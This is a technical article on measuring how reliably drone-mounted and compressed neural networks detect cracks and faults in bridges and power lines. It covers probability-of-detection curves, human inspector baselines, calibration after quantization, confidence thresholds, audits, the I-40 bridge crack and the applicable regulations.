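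A single miss makes the test longer:

| Misses | Defects needed to claim 90% detection with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

A system that finds 95% of defects has only a 23% chance (0.95²⁹) of finding all 29 in the test, so failing does not show that a system is bad.

By the same arithmetic, even a network that found all four photographs of peeling paint in the power-line comparison would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that its detection rate was at least 47%, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Faults such as a missing glass insulator have no size to plot detection against, so a utility would need about 29 examples of each kind.

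Each trial also needs a different defect. Ten overlapping photographs of one crack do not count as ten trials, because whatever makes the crack hard to see in one photograph probably makes it hard to see in the others. Fitting one curve across all sizes uses the data more efficiently than testing each size separately, because every crack helps to determine the whole curve. Kompanets and colleagues cite a guideline of at least 60 samples for one curve.

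### What human inspectors find

A network's PoD curve means little without a curve for human inspectors to compare it with. Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, built a steel frame at Purdue University in Indiana that imitates a highway bridge, with the specimens about 7.6 m above the ground. The painted part contained 70 known cracks between 13 and 137 mm long. The team grew some cracks by loading the steel repeatedly in a laboratory and cut others at rivet holes with a fine electrical wire. Thirty working inspectors examined the steel at close range from a lift.

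On average, the inspectors took just over four hours and found 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65%. The best inspector found 60 and the worst 22. The inspectors also reported an average of 90 cracks that did not exist, about two for every real one they found, with individual totals ranging from 14 to 268. Those who reported more false cracks did not find more real ones.

The fitted curve reaches 50% detection at a crack length of 25 mm and 90% at 140 mm, which is slightly longer than any crack in the test. Inspectors differed so much that the team could not state the 140 mm figure with 95% confidence. Three inspectors were no better at finding long cracks than short ones, and excluding them lowers the 90% length to 114 mm.

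Detection depended on the type of crack as well as its length. All 30 inspectors missed an 83 mm crack at the edge of a weld, while 23 of them found the shortest crack, 13 mm long, at a rivet hole. Cracks at rivet holes were about 16 percentage points more likely to be found than the other two types at the same length. The study produced 2,100 hits and misses, but from only 70 different cracks, so it provides less evidence about cracks than 2,100 results from different cracks would.

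Campbell and colleagues abandoned two other parts of the study after 11 inspectors had tried them. In one, inspectors looked up from the ground and found 4% of the cracks, partly because the steel hid some of them. In the other, they inspected weathering steel, which forms a protective coat of rust, and found 11%. Rust had gradually covered the cracks because the specimens carried no traffic to keep the surfaces fresh. Anyone who builds specimens for testing drones will have to check regularly that the defects are still visible.

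These results also suggest that when developers score a network against an inspector's notes, perhaps a third of the defects may be missing from the labels. Testing on specimens with known cracks avoids this problem.

### Drones and people on the same steel

*Benchmarking Unmanned Aerial Systems-Assisted Inspection of Steel Bridges for Fatigue Cracks* (Dorafshan, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) compared drone inspections with hands-on inspections of the same specimens by 30 inspectors. Four inspectors examined the specimens with a drone, and 19 others watched the videos at a desk. Crack detection was comparable, but the hands-on inspections were more accurate. In an earlier test, reported in *Fatigue Crack Detection Using Unmanned Aerial Systems in Fracture Critical Inspection* (Dorafshan, Thomas and Maguire, 2018), the best drone roughly matched the average of the 30 inspectors at a training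 structure.

Four pilots are a small sample when individual inspectors find from 31% to 86% of the cracks. Campbell, in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, found large differences between inspectors whether or not they used a drone. In both drone tests, people looked for the cracks, not a network. The results suggest that a drone's camera can record many of the cracks an inspector would find by hand. A network needs those images to find the cracks, but it may still miss them.

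A flight in Idaho went much worse. In *Fatigue Crack Detection Using Unmanned Aerial Systems in Under-Bridge Inspection*, Dorafshan, Maguire and colleagues (2017) first found, in a laboratory and under a test bridge, that a small DJI Mavic had to be within about 25 cm of a fatigue crack to photograph it. They also wrote a program that traces sharp edges in a photograph, which marked more than 80% of the crack's length on average in the Mavic's test pictures.

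In March 2017 the team flew the Mavic under the Fall River Bridge near Ashton, where inspectors had already found two fatigue cracks on one of the floor beams and marked them in black. Gusts reached about 40 km/h, so the pilot stayed about 75 cm from the steel for most of the flight, three times the distance that had worked in earlier tests. Over the river, the drone's downward sonar made it drift with the current, so the team inspected only the first four of the 15 floor beams.

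About 90 minutes of flying produced 162 photographs. The pictures showed rust, damaged concrete and poor paint, but neither of the known cracks. The inspectors' black lines were clearly visible, and the edge-tracing program marked their full length. Counting the program's output on that beam as a detection would have credited it with finding a crack that nobody could see in the photograph. The program was not a neural network, but a network can make the same mistake if its training photographs often show marks next to cracks.

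### A network's curve for cracks in steel bridges

Kompanets and colleagues produced the PoD curve most relevant to inspection by neural network. They used Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of an image and then examines each one. They trained it on about 80% of 6,163 photographs from routine inspections of steel bridges and reserved 239 for the PoD test. In those 239 photographs, inspectors' marks on the steel showed the length of the crack.

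With the confidence threshold set at 0.01, so low that the software keeps almost every box, the network missed the crack in 10% of the images and raised a false alarm in 20%. This threshold was chosen to keep misses low, despite the false alarms. The fitted parameters of the probability of detection (PoD) curve are β₀ = −1.890 and β₁ = 0.858. For a 50 mm crack, the natural log of the crack size a in millimetres is 3.91, so the exponent is −1.890 + 0.858 × 3.91 = 1.47, and the PoD is 1 / (1 + e^−1.47), or 0.81.

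They compared the curve with two for human inspectors. One is that of Campbell and colleagues. The other comes from DNV GL, a company that certifies ships and offshore structures, and combines data with expert opinion. The three formulas give the following chances of detection:

| Crack length | Network | Inspectors, Campbell and colleagues | Inspectors, DNV GL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
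| 50 mm | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 150 mm | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 300 mm | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.88 |

The network does better than both groups of inspectors on short cracks. On cracks longer than 150 mm it does worse than the inspectors at Purdue, although that part of their curve is extrapolated from cracks no longer than 137 mm. Kompanets and colleagues suggest that the network may classify long cracks as background because a photograph of a long crack inevitably includes a lot of the surrounding structure.

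They also simulated inspections of many cracks with random lengths and added up the length that each method would miss. With an average crack length of 37 mm and a wide spread, the network missed 20% of the total length, the Purdue inspectors 34% and the DNV GL inspectors 43%. With an average of 372 mm, the figures were 3.7%, 1.7% and 9.2%. The best method therefore depends on the cracks a bridge is likely to have.

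### The effect of resolution

Kompanets and colleagues then added image resolution to the model. With r as the number of pixels per millimetre, the exponent becomes

−3.446 + 0.881 × log a + 1.058 × log r.

The table converts r into distance for a camera whose pixels each cover 0.000125 radians, using the formula from the discussion of crack width in pixels.

| Pixels per mm | Distance | PoD, 50 mm crack | PoD, 300 mm crack |
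|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 m | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 5.3 m | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.7 m | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 17 | 0.5 m | 0.95 | 0.99 |

(The paper gives a distance of 7 m for 1.5 pixels per millimetre, but its own formula gives 5.3 m.)

Doubling the distance, for example by flying at 6 m instead of 3 m, roughly halves the odds of detecting a crack. Halving the crack's length has about the same effect.

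Kompanets and colleagues conclude that the network beats conventional inspection at every crack length if the camera is sharp enough and stays within 3 m. Their formulas support this only when the network is compared with the DNV GL curve. At 3.3 pixels per millimetre, which meets their conditions, the network has a 0.95 probability of finding a 300 mm crack, compared with 0.995 for the Purdue inspectors.

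### Why the network's curve is probably too high for a drone

The biggest reason for caution is that an inspector had already found every crack in the test photographs, and probably pointed the camera at it, so the data left out any cracks that inspectors had missed. At Purdue, by contrast, the inspectors had to search 147 specimens without knowing which were cracked. The network had the easier task, so its lead on short cracks may shrink or disappear when it has to search a whole bridge.

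Kompanets and colleagues chose the 239 images because inspectors' marks in them showed the crack's length, and some other photographs in the collection also contain marks. The network could have learned that a marked surface usually has a crack. Someone could check this by digitally painting over the marks and rerunning the test, or by photographing new cracks before the inspector marks them.

Under the test's generous rule, a predicted box counted as a hit if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.2, or if it covered at least 80% of the true box, however large the predicted box was. Kompanets and colleagues chose this rule because a crack is so thin that a slightly misplaced box overlaps the true one poorly. The rule is reasonable if a person will look at the image anyway, but less suitable for a drone that steers toward the box for a close-up or sends only the pixels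 inside it.

All 239 images contain a crack, so the 20% false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how often the system would flag clean steel, which makes up most of what a drone photographs on a real flight. At the same rate, an inspector would have to dismiss 1,000 images from a survey with 5,000 clean frames.

The resolution figures also describe the original photographs, which the network rescales to 1,500 pixels on the longer side. A photograph 4,608 pixels wide with 3 pixels per millimetre therefore reaches the network with about 1 pixel per millimetre. A drone operator with a different camera or input size cannot use the table directly to choose a safe distance.

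Finally, the team did not compress this network or run it on a drone. They trained it on a data-center graphics card, and its 1,500-pixel input is more than twice as wide as that of many onboard detectors. The curve is best treated as an optimistic estimate for a large network, but developers of small networks could copy the method behind it.

### Purdue's tests for inspection drones

In the United States, no standard specifies what a drone must be able to see before an owner uses it to inspect a bridge. Agencies often have to rely on what vendors tell them, according to *Development of an Integrated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Validation Center* (Connor and Capa Salinas, 2025). Connor and Capa Salinas developed a set of tests at Purdue for ten state transportation departments and the Federal Highway Administration.

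The main test takes place in an evaluation chamber, a 12-metre shipping container with its own lighting and no satellite positioning signal. It holds seven structures that imitate parts of a bridge, such as a round pier, the inside of a box girder and a set of cross-braces. Among them are fifteen damaged steel pieces and one cracked concrete piece, and printed photographs of corrosion, cracks and other defects cover the surfaces. Three charts with lines of known width show how much detail the camera records. The pilot must stay outside and fly by looking through the entrance or watching the video.

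Afterwards, the inspector writes a report on the defects, and an examiner scores the report to award one of three certification levels. The sponsors keep the exact layout confidential, and an examiner can swap the printed photographs, so a team cannot easily prepare for a particular arrangement.

Separate tests cover wind and extreme temperatures, which the chamber excludes. In the wind test, the drone photographs resolution charts while flying in varying wind speeds. The temperature test checks how the drone performs at different temperatures. A practical test then repeats the inspection under conditions like those at a real bridge, and a checklist covers flight rules and good practice.

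These tests assess the aircraft, camera, pilot and inspector together. A neural network would affect the result only if the inspector used its output to write the report, and even then a good inspector could compensate for a poor network. The score also combines many kinds of defect, so it does not give the probability of detecting a crack of a given size.

Developers could still use the chamber to test a network by running it on the recorded video and comparing its reports with the examiner's list of defects. Printed photographs are a weak substitute for real damage, because a network may react to the edge of the print and a flat picture does not cast shadows that change as the drone moves. The steel pieces and the cracked concrete would give more trustworthy results, but 16 pieces are too few for a PoD curve.

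### What developers call field validation

Developers of onboard networks often report a test on a real drone, but the test usually shows only that the software runs in flight. They usually measure accuracy separately, on stored images. The 2-bit crack classifier on a Jetson Orin NX is typical, because its training and test images came from the same flight.

The drone took almost one photograph a second, so neighboring photographs probably overlap, and a random split would put the same concrete in both the training and test sets. Splitting by structure avoids this by keeping all the photographs of one bridge for the test. Splitting by flight would not be enough if two flights covered the same wall.

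Road agencies have paid for larger trials. In *Traffic Disruption-free Bridge Inspection Initiative with Robotic Systems*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) evaluated drones, crawling robots and other equipment at 59 bridges for a group of states led by Missouri. They trained a small YOLO detector on magnified pictures from a crawling robot, and say it finds weld defects efficiently and effectively in real time. Their abstract gives no hit rate, and they note that the bridges they chose had few defects of few types. They drew a probability-of-detection (PoD) curve with a 95% lower bound for a corrosion sensor, not for the YOLO detector.

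In New Mexico, Almasi, Zhang and Zhang (2026) scored their crack and spalling networks on test images (*Development of UAS-enabled Bridge Deck Inspection System from Investigation to Implementation*). They also examined two cracks on one bridge, 0.51 mm and 1.53 mm wide, before and after correcting the photographs for lens distortion. Two cracks are enough to check a measuring method but far too few to estimate how many cracks the system would miss.

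Kompanets and colleagues cite a case study in which a drone with automated crack detection found cracks on a few concrete piers that a human inspector had missed. They know of no comparison between computer vision and conventional inspectors, other than their own, that goes beyond such case studies. The Dutch railway manager ProRail and the national road agency Rijkswaterstaat helped them obtain information about cracks, so their curve is the closest thing to a hit rate from an infrastructure owner.

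No utility, railway or road agency seems to have published what share of the known defects on its own structures an onboard network reported. Some may have measured this privately, but until one publishes its results, buyers have no independent figure to compare with a vendor's hit rate.

### A paired test for a compressed network

None of these studies shows whether compression makes a drone miss more defects in the field. To find out, a developer can fly once and run both versions of the network on the same frames. Wind, light, distance and blur then affect both equally, and any difference comes from the network and the computer that runs it. The test could go as follows:

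1. Choose specimens with defects of known size, in the range that the owner cares about, and a larger number of sound specimens. Measure the defects by a more reliable method than looking, and leave no marks on them.
2. Fly past them at the distance and speed planned for real inspections, on several days with different light and wind. Save every frame at full quality.
3. Run the compressed network on the aircraft's computer and the original on a workstation, feeding both the same saved frames.
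4. Using other photographs, set each version's confidence threshold in advance so that both raise the same number of false alarms.
5. Count a defect as found if the system reports it in at least one frame, or by whatever rule the operator will use in service.
6. Compare the misses separately for each range of defect sizes.

The fourth step matters because conversion can shift the confidence scores, as it did for the large YOLOv8 crack detector. If both versions use the same threshold, the compressed one could look worse because its scores are lower, or better because it reports more detections, both correct and false.

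The compressed network's log from the flight is also worth keeping. If the network missed a crack during the flight but found it when the developer replayed the saved frames, the software probably skipped frames or fell behind. Retraining the network would not fix this timing fault.

Suppose that the specimens contain 120 cracks in concrete and the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

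| Crack width | Cracks | Both found | Only original found | Only compressed found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 mm | 40 | 14 | 9 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 mm | 40 | 31 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Over 0.6 mm | 40 | 38 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 120 | 83 | 12 | 4 | 21 |

The original network found 95 cracks and the compressed version found 87, so recall fell from 79% to 73%. Nearly all of that loss was in the narrowest cracks, where recall fell from 58% to 38%. The compressed network is almost as good as the original for an owner who only needs to find cracks wider than 0.3 mm, but much worse for one who wants early warning.

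Only the cracks that one version found and the other missed help show whether compression made a difference. Among the narrowest cracks, the two versions disagreed on ten, and the original found nine of those. If compression made no difference, the chance of the original finding nine or more of the ten would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. In the middle range the split is three to two, which is no evidence of a difference.

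Pairing makes the test more sensitive. With these numbers, the 20-point drop in recall for the narrowest cracks has a standard error of about 7 points. If the developer had tested the two versions on separate sets of 40 cracks, the standard error would have been about 11 points, and chance could more easily have produced the same drop.

The developer should also fit a PoD curve to each version, because an owner needs to know the absolute chance of finding a crack as well as how much compression changes it. The 16 cracks under 0.3 mm that neither version found are a larger problem than the eight extra cracks missed after compression. Taking images from a shorter distance or tiling them might help find those 16, but better quantization would not.

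Much of the material needed for a test on steel already exists. The Purdue frame has cracks of known length, and results from 30 inspectors provide a human baseline. If the videos from the 2021 drone comparison survive, a developer could run an original and a compressed network on them without a new flight, and compare the results with those of the 19 people who watched the same recordings. The developer would have to train both networks on other steel, and the quality of the stored video might limit what either could find.

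If the original network finds 59 defects in a test and the compressed version finds all of them too, compression could still be losing up to 5% of the defects the original would find, with 95% confidence (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). Lowering that limit to 2% would take 149 defects. Few owners could afford to build that many specimens, so the rest would probably have to come from real structures, where somebody has to climb up and check for defects.

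## Confidence thresholds, second checks and human review

A recall figure from a field test applies only to the confidence threshold used in that test, because the software reports fewer defects as the threshold rises. Whoever runs the inspection has to choose the threshold and decide what happens to images that score below it.

### From a score to a decision

A crack classifier with two classes computes a raw score for "crack" and another for "clean", then converts them into two probabilities that add up to 1. The software reports a crack if its probability is above the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if a missed crack costs the owner as much as a false alarm. Otherwise a report is worthwhile when

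p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm,

where p is the probability that the frame shows a crack. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/51, or about 0.02. Kompanets and colleagues used 0.01 for steel bridges to keep misses low.

This calculation works only if the score behaves like a real probability. A network has good confidence calibration if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

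ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

With invented numbers for 1,000 photographs:

| Average confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 0.047 |

This network is overconfident by nearly 5 points on average. Even a low ECE would be weak reassurance for inspection, because most frames are clean and dominate the average. If 100 of 10,000 frames show a defect and the network confidently calls all of them clean, those errors raise the ECE by at most 0.01. It is more useful to check what share of the frames with a predicted crack probability near 0.02 actually show a crack.

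### How quantization changes confidence

*On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks* (Kuang and Wong, 2023) tested post-training quantization on three small classifiers designed for phones and similar devices, using small everyday pictures and microscope images of tissue. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose as the number of bits fell, and it was highest when the activations had only 4 bits. On the everyday pictures, MobileOne was the best calibrated of the three networks at 32-bit precision (FP32), but its quantized versions were very badly calibrated. Developers therefore cannot assume that a compressed network is as well calibrated as the original.

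Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a network's confidence, divides all raw scores by one constant chosen using labeled images. If the raw score for "crack" is 3 higher than the score for "clean", the crack probability is 95%. Dividing the scores by 2 reduces the difference to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. In Kuang and Wong's tests, this corrected the confidence of most networks but not of MobileOne with 4-bit weights, and large gaps between confidence and accuracy remained in the networks that used 4 bits throughout.

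*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* reports a partly contrary result for vision-language models that classify a photograph by comparing it with short texts. Of 20,160 test runs with 8-bit weights and activations, nearly 40% had better calibration than in FP32, and 8.5% had better accuracy as well. Calibration often improved in models trained on carefully selected images, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 49% in those trained on noisy web images.

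The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The newer one also found that PTQ generally left the models' confidence scale out of date and that quantization-aware training (QAT) was needed to maintain or improve calibration. Retuning the scale, a form of temperature scaling, reduced the quantized models' average ECE to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the FP32 models. The FP32 models kept the scale from their original training, so much of that advantage probably comes from retuning rather than quantization.

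Neither study used inspection photographs. Kuang and Wong's networks are closer in size to those a drone carries, so their warning is more relevant. However, most drones use 8-bit networks, and the damage was greatest at 4 bits.

### Setting the threshold again

Suppose the original network scores "crack" 0.6 higher than "clean" for a faint crack, which gives a probability of 0.65. Rounding lowers this difference by 0.8, to −0.2, and the probability drops to 0.45, so the drone no longer reports the crack at the old threshold of 0.5. If rounding lowers the difference by 0.8 on every frame, a threshold of 0.31 restores all the original decisions. If it lowers the difference more for cracks than for clean concrete, the two groups overlap more, and no threshold can separate them as well as before.

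The best setting can move a long way, as the large YOLOv8 crack detector showed when its best threshold fell to zero after conversion.

To set the threshold, a developer can run the compressed network on the aircraft's computer with labeled photographs not used in training or range calibration. With 60 photographs of different defects, a threshold equal to the fourth-lowest score finds 57 of them, or 95%. This estimate is rough because it depends on the few lowest scores. With 95% confidence, the true miss rate could be as high as 12%. The developer should then count the false alarms on ordinary flight frames, because they determine how much work the inspector gets.

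Temperature scaling does not replace the threshold test. For a two-class network, it changes the confidence scores but not the order of the frames, so it can't separate a crack from a stain that scores higher. The developer needs to repeat the test whenever the chip, the runtime or the activation ranges change.

Some systems use two confidence thresholds. *A Reliability-Aware Measurement Framework for Broken Glass Insulator Detection* (Younes, Attia and Menasria, 2026) describes a method that accepts high-scoring boxes, rejects low-scoring ones, and passes those in between to a small program that also uses the box's size, shape and position. Correct detections had an average confidence of 0.82 and false ones 0.43. Across five rounds of testing, the method reduced false alarms from 30 to 9 in a setting that favors precision, and to 13 in one that favors recall.

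These figures are probably optimistic, because the team tuned the zones on the same images it used for scoring. Every photograph contains a broken insulator, so the test does not show how often the system would flag an intact one. The position check works because pilots usually center the insulator in the picture, but the insulator may not be centered when software flies the drone.

### A second network for uncertain insulators

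Kang (2026), in *Edge AI Implementation and Model Optimisation for Real-Time Remote Inspection*, a bachelor's thesis, describes a power-line system that uses confidence to decide which insulators deserve a second look. A single network that both finds insulators and judges each glass disc needs large input images, which slows it down. Kang divides the work between two YOLO11n detectors, both running in FP16 on a Jetson Orin NX:

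1. A locating network finds the insulator strings in an image 640 pixels wide.
2. The software computes the entropy of each detection from its confidence.
3. If the entropy is low, the software accepts the insulator as free of defects.
4. If the entropy is high, the software cuts out that part of the image and passes it to a defect network, which examines the discs.

Entropy measures how undecided a probability is. For a yes-or-no answer with confidence p, the formula is

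H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1:

| Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |

With an entropy cutoff of 0.5, an insulator detected with a confidence of 0.6 goes to the defect network and one detected at 0.95 does not. Above a confidence of 0.5, entropy falls as confidence rises, so the rule is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.89 and adds no information beyond the confidence score.

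A broken insulator that the locating network scores at 0.95 never reaches the defect network. Suppose a line has 50 broken insulators, and the locating network is confident about 20 of them (the numbers are invented). The defect network examines the other 30 and finds 27. The whole system has then found 27 of 50, or 54%, although the defect network found 90% of what it examined. In general,

recall of the system = share of defects passed on × recall of the defect network,

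so even a perfect defect network could not raise recall above 60%.

Kang trained the locating network to find insulator strings, and a string with one broken disc still looks very much like an insulator. The network may therefore give damaged strings high confidence scores. The rule works only if damage lowers those scores, which a developer can test by plotting them for broken and intact strings.

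Passing every insulator to the defect network would remove the problem. Rey and colleagues measured 40 images a second for a similar detector on the weaker Orin Nano. At that speed, checking 12 insulators on a tower would take about 0.3 s, a short delay given that the drone has to circle the tower anyway.

Any inspection system whose first stage discards images has the same upper limit on recall, including Farahani and colleagues' arrangement, in which a detector passes only suspicious regions to a language model. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) tests the first stage of such a system on 249 images of cloth, 20 of them defective. Even if it found all 20, the test would show only that its recall was at least 86%, with 95% confidence. The paper uses a separate set of 172 defective and 30 clean images to choose the second network, and rightly warns that results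 from one set do not carry over to the other.

### Other ways to catch a wrong answer

Software can also try to detect images unlike those the network trained on and send them to a person. The simplest version of this out-of-distribution detection flags any image whose top score is low. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, quantization sometimes improved detection, but it also made the models less accurate on images that differed from their training data and more dependent on misleading background cues. Out-of-distribution detection could warn an operator that a network trained on concrete is processing images of painted steel. It would probably not flag a faint crack in familiar concrete, because the image as a whole looks normal.

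Another approach is to run the network many times with random parts switched off and set aside images on which the answers vary. Singhal and Srinivasan (2024), in *Extracting Usable Predictions from Quantized Networks through Uncertainty Quantification for OOD Detection*, tried this with two INT8 classifiers on 100 small everyday pictures. One set aside 23 pictures, 15 of them misclassified, and the other set aside 19, 15 of them misclassified. The classifiers made 28 and 29 errors in total, so the method missed about half of them. It had to run the network 50 times per picture. With heavy noise it set aside 19 of 20 pictures, and at that rate a person would have to examine almost every image from a flight.

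One way to catch errors is to compare two copies of the same network at different precisions and distrust answers on which they disagree. Khan and Allan Kevin T (2026) tested this in *One Model, Two Precisions*, using two small language models and 8,398 multiple-choice questions. They scored each warning signal by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the smaller model, the best measure of disagreement scored 0.684, about the same as the 0.682 for the entropy of the 8-bit copy's own answer. Disagreement was no better than entropy for the larger model either.

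This result should carry over to images at least in part, because two copies of one network have the same training and make most of the same mistakes. Rounding mainly changes answers with narrow margins, which already have high entropy. Giving the 8-bit copy the same question again with the answer options reordered worked better, scoring 0.732. The nearest equivalent on a drone is probably a second photograph from another angle, which changes the light and the background as well as the numbers inside the network.

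A larger network on the ground is a stronger check, because it can use full precision, larger images and tiling. With 35 tiles per photograph and 40 tiles a second, a computer would need about 77 minutes for the 5,300 photographs of the Iowa survey. An inspector could then look at every frame that only the ground network flags. The ground network should preferably have a different design and different training images, since a network trained on the same photographs may miss the same defects.

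### Auditing the frames reported clean

These automatic checks don't show how many defects remain, so someone has to review a random sample of the frames that the system reported clean. If the reviewer finds no defective frames in a sample of n, the true share of defective frames among those reported clean is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the reviewer finds one defective frame and 6.3/n if they find two.

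A small share can still mean many missed defects, because there are so many clean frames. Take the compressed network from the earlier example, which found 80 defects in 10,000 frames and labeled 9,435 frames clean. The table shows what an audit without any finds would prove:

| Clean frames audited | Defective frames that could remain | Lowest recall consistent with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 92 | 47% |
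| 1,000 | 26 | 75% |
| 2,700 | 8 | 91% |

An owner who wants to show recall of at least 90% therefore needs a person to examine about 2,700 images, more than a quarter of the frames from the flight. At 10 seconds a frame, that takes seven and a half hours. The reviewer will also miss some defects. If reviewers noticed only 65% of them, the share of cracks that inspectors found by hand at Purdue, the audit would need about 4,100 frames.

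Few operators will audit a random sample of frames after every flight. They could combine audits over a season, provided that the network, the threshold and the kind of structure stay the same. Checking the frames that score just below the threshold should find defects faster, but it can't replace the random sample, because defects that the network confidently misses have very low scores.

### Guiding the camera, ranking images and discarding them

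How much harm a miss does depends on what the operator uses the onboard result for.

| Use | Effect of a miss | Can anyone find the defect later? |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding the camera | the drone takes no close-up | perhaps, in the wider photographs |
| Ranking images for people | the photograph moves down the list | yes, if the reviewer gets that far |
| Deciding which images to keep | the software deletes the photograph | no |

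If the drone built by Riss and colleagues misses an insulator, it takes no close-ups of it, but an engineer who knows how many insulators the tower has can notice the missing close-ups and send the drone back.

Ranking photographs by score requires no threshold or calibration, as long as the scores place most defects near the top. The reviewer starts with the most suspicious photographs and continues as long as time allows. Compression could still move a faint crack from 500th place to 3,000th, so recording where the reviewer stopped is useful.

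Deciding which images to keep is the riskiest use, because deleting the others destroys the evidence of any errors. Nobody can audit deleted frames, run a better network on them, or compare them with next year's photographs. The operator can still calculate precision from the remaining frames, but not recall. Retraining is also less effective, since the saved photographs contain only the defects that the network already finds.

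Deleting the photographs in which the network finds no defects is usually not worth the storage it saves. At 10 MB each, 5,300 photographs take up 53 GB, which fits on an ordinary memory card. A drone with a poor radio link can transmit only its findings and keep everything else on board until it lands. If storage is short, the software should keep a random sample of the clean frames, large enough for an audit.

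According to Connor and Capa Salinas, later inspectors can also compare stored images with the current condition to identify overlooked defects.

### The crack on the I-40 bridge

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi between Memphis and Arkansas. On May 11, 2021, inspectors from the engineering firm Michael Baker International were checking its cables when they saw a fracture in a tie girder, one of the long steel boxes that hold the ends of the arches together. The authorities closed the bridge until August 2. Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* puts the cost of repairs and follow-up inspections at $10 million.

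*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a frame from a May 2019 drone inspection video in which the crack is already visible. The crack then ran through the outer side plate and probably the bottom plate. By 2021 it had completely broken the side plate and the top plate. A kayaker's photograph from 2016 also appears to show it.

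According to the Arkansas Department of Transportation's *ARDOT Confirms Failure in Inspection Process* (2021), the drone was filming the cables and the upper part of the bridge, not the steel below, and the evidence went unnoticed.

Hands-on inspections also missed the crack in the I-40 bridge. Inspectors were supposed to examine the girder from within arm's length every year, as UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022) explains. One inspector was responsible for that part of the bridge in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. The 2019 and 2020 inspection reports did not mention the crack, according to CBS News' *Inspector who missed major crack in I-40 bridge twice is fired*. ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* reports that the dismissed inspector blamed unsafe inspection equipment.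 A different inspector, who had never worked on that section, missed the crack in 2018.

The department's own review recommended that the same person not inspect such a bridge twice in a row. The reasoning also applies to software, because a second check by the same inspector, or by a copy of the same network, is likely to repeat the first check's mistakes.

As far as the investigators' accounts show, no neural network analyzed the 2019 video, so the case is no evidence about how well networks find cracks. It does show the value of keeping images, because the video let investigators establish that the crack was there in 2019 and how far it had grown. A drone that saved only frames with suspected cable damage might have deleted the frame showing the crack. Keeping the video was not enough, though, because nobody searched it for damage to parts other than the cables. A network on the ground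 could have done that cheaply, but whether it would have flagged this crack is unknown.

Even a perfect camera system would have found the crack late. It began as two cracks that formed inside a weld when the girder was fabricated, and it became visible only after breaking through the surface. An ultrasonic test in 1982 recorded a small flaw in the same weld but missed the two larger cracks. In December 2021, the Federal Highway Administration told states to test similar bridges with ultrasound.

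### What the rules require

US rules already limit what a drone can replace when inspecting the most critical steel parts. Connor and Capa Salinas explain that a "non-redundant steel tension member" is a main steel part under tension whose failure could bring down part or all of a bridge. The I-40 tie girder is an example. Inspectors must examine such parts hands-on, from within arm's length, every 12, 24 or 48 months. Drone photographs can help them decide where to look, but they must still examine the part in person even if the software reports no crack. Routine inspections call for a general evaluation of the structure, which leaves more room for drones.

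It is unclear whether inspection software counts as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by the danger they pose. The high-risk category includes safety components used in managing and operating critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, critical infrastructure here means road traffic, essential digital infrastructure, and the utilities that provide electricity, heating, gas or water. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes these safety components as ones whose failure could endanger people's life and health.

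A network that decides which power-line faults reach an engineer might fit that description, since a miss can lead to a fire. A developer could reply that the software only helps with maintenance and does not control the grid. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Having an engineer review the results therefore does not rule out high-risk status, as the law firm Cuatrecasas points out. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with authority.

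The other route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that needs assessment by an outside body. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* lists laws on machinery, radio equipment and aviation among those concerned. This route is more likely to matter for software that steers the drone near a live wire than for software that labels photographs.

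An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed both sets of high-risk rules, so neither applies yet. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for the infrastructure route and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Most of the technical standards that would help developers show compliance are still being prepared. In the meantime, a utility that buys an inspection system will have to write its own requirements for recall, audits and stored images into the contract.
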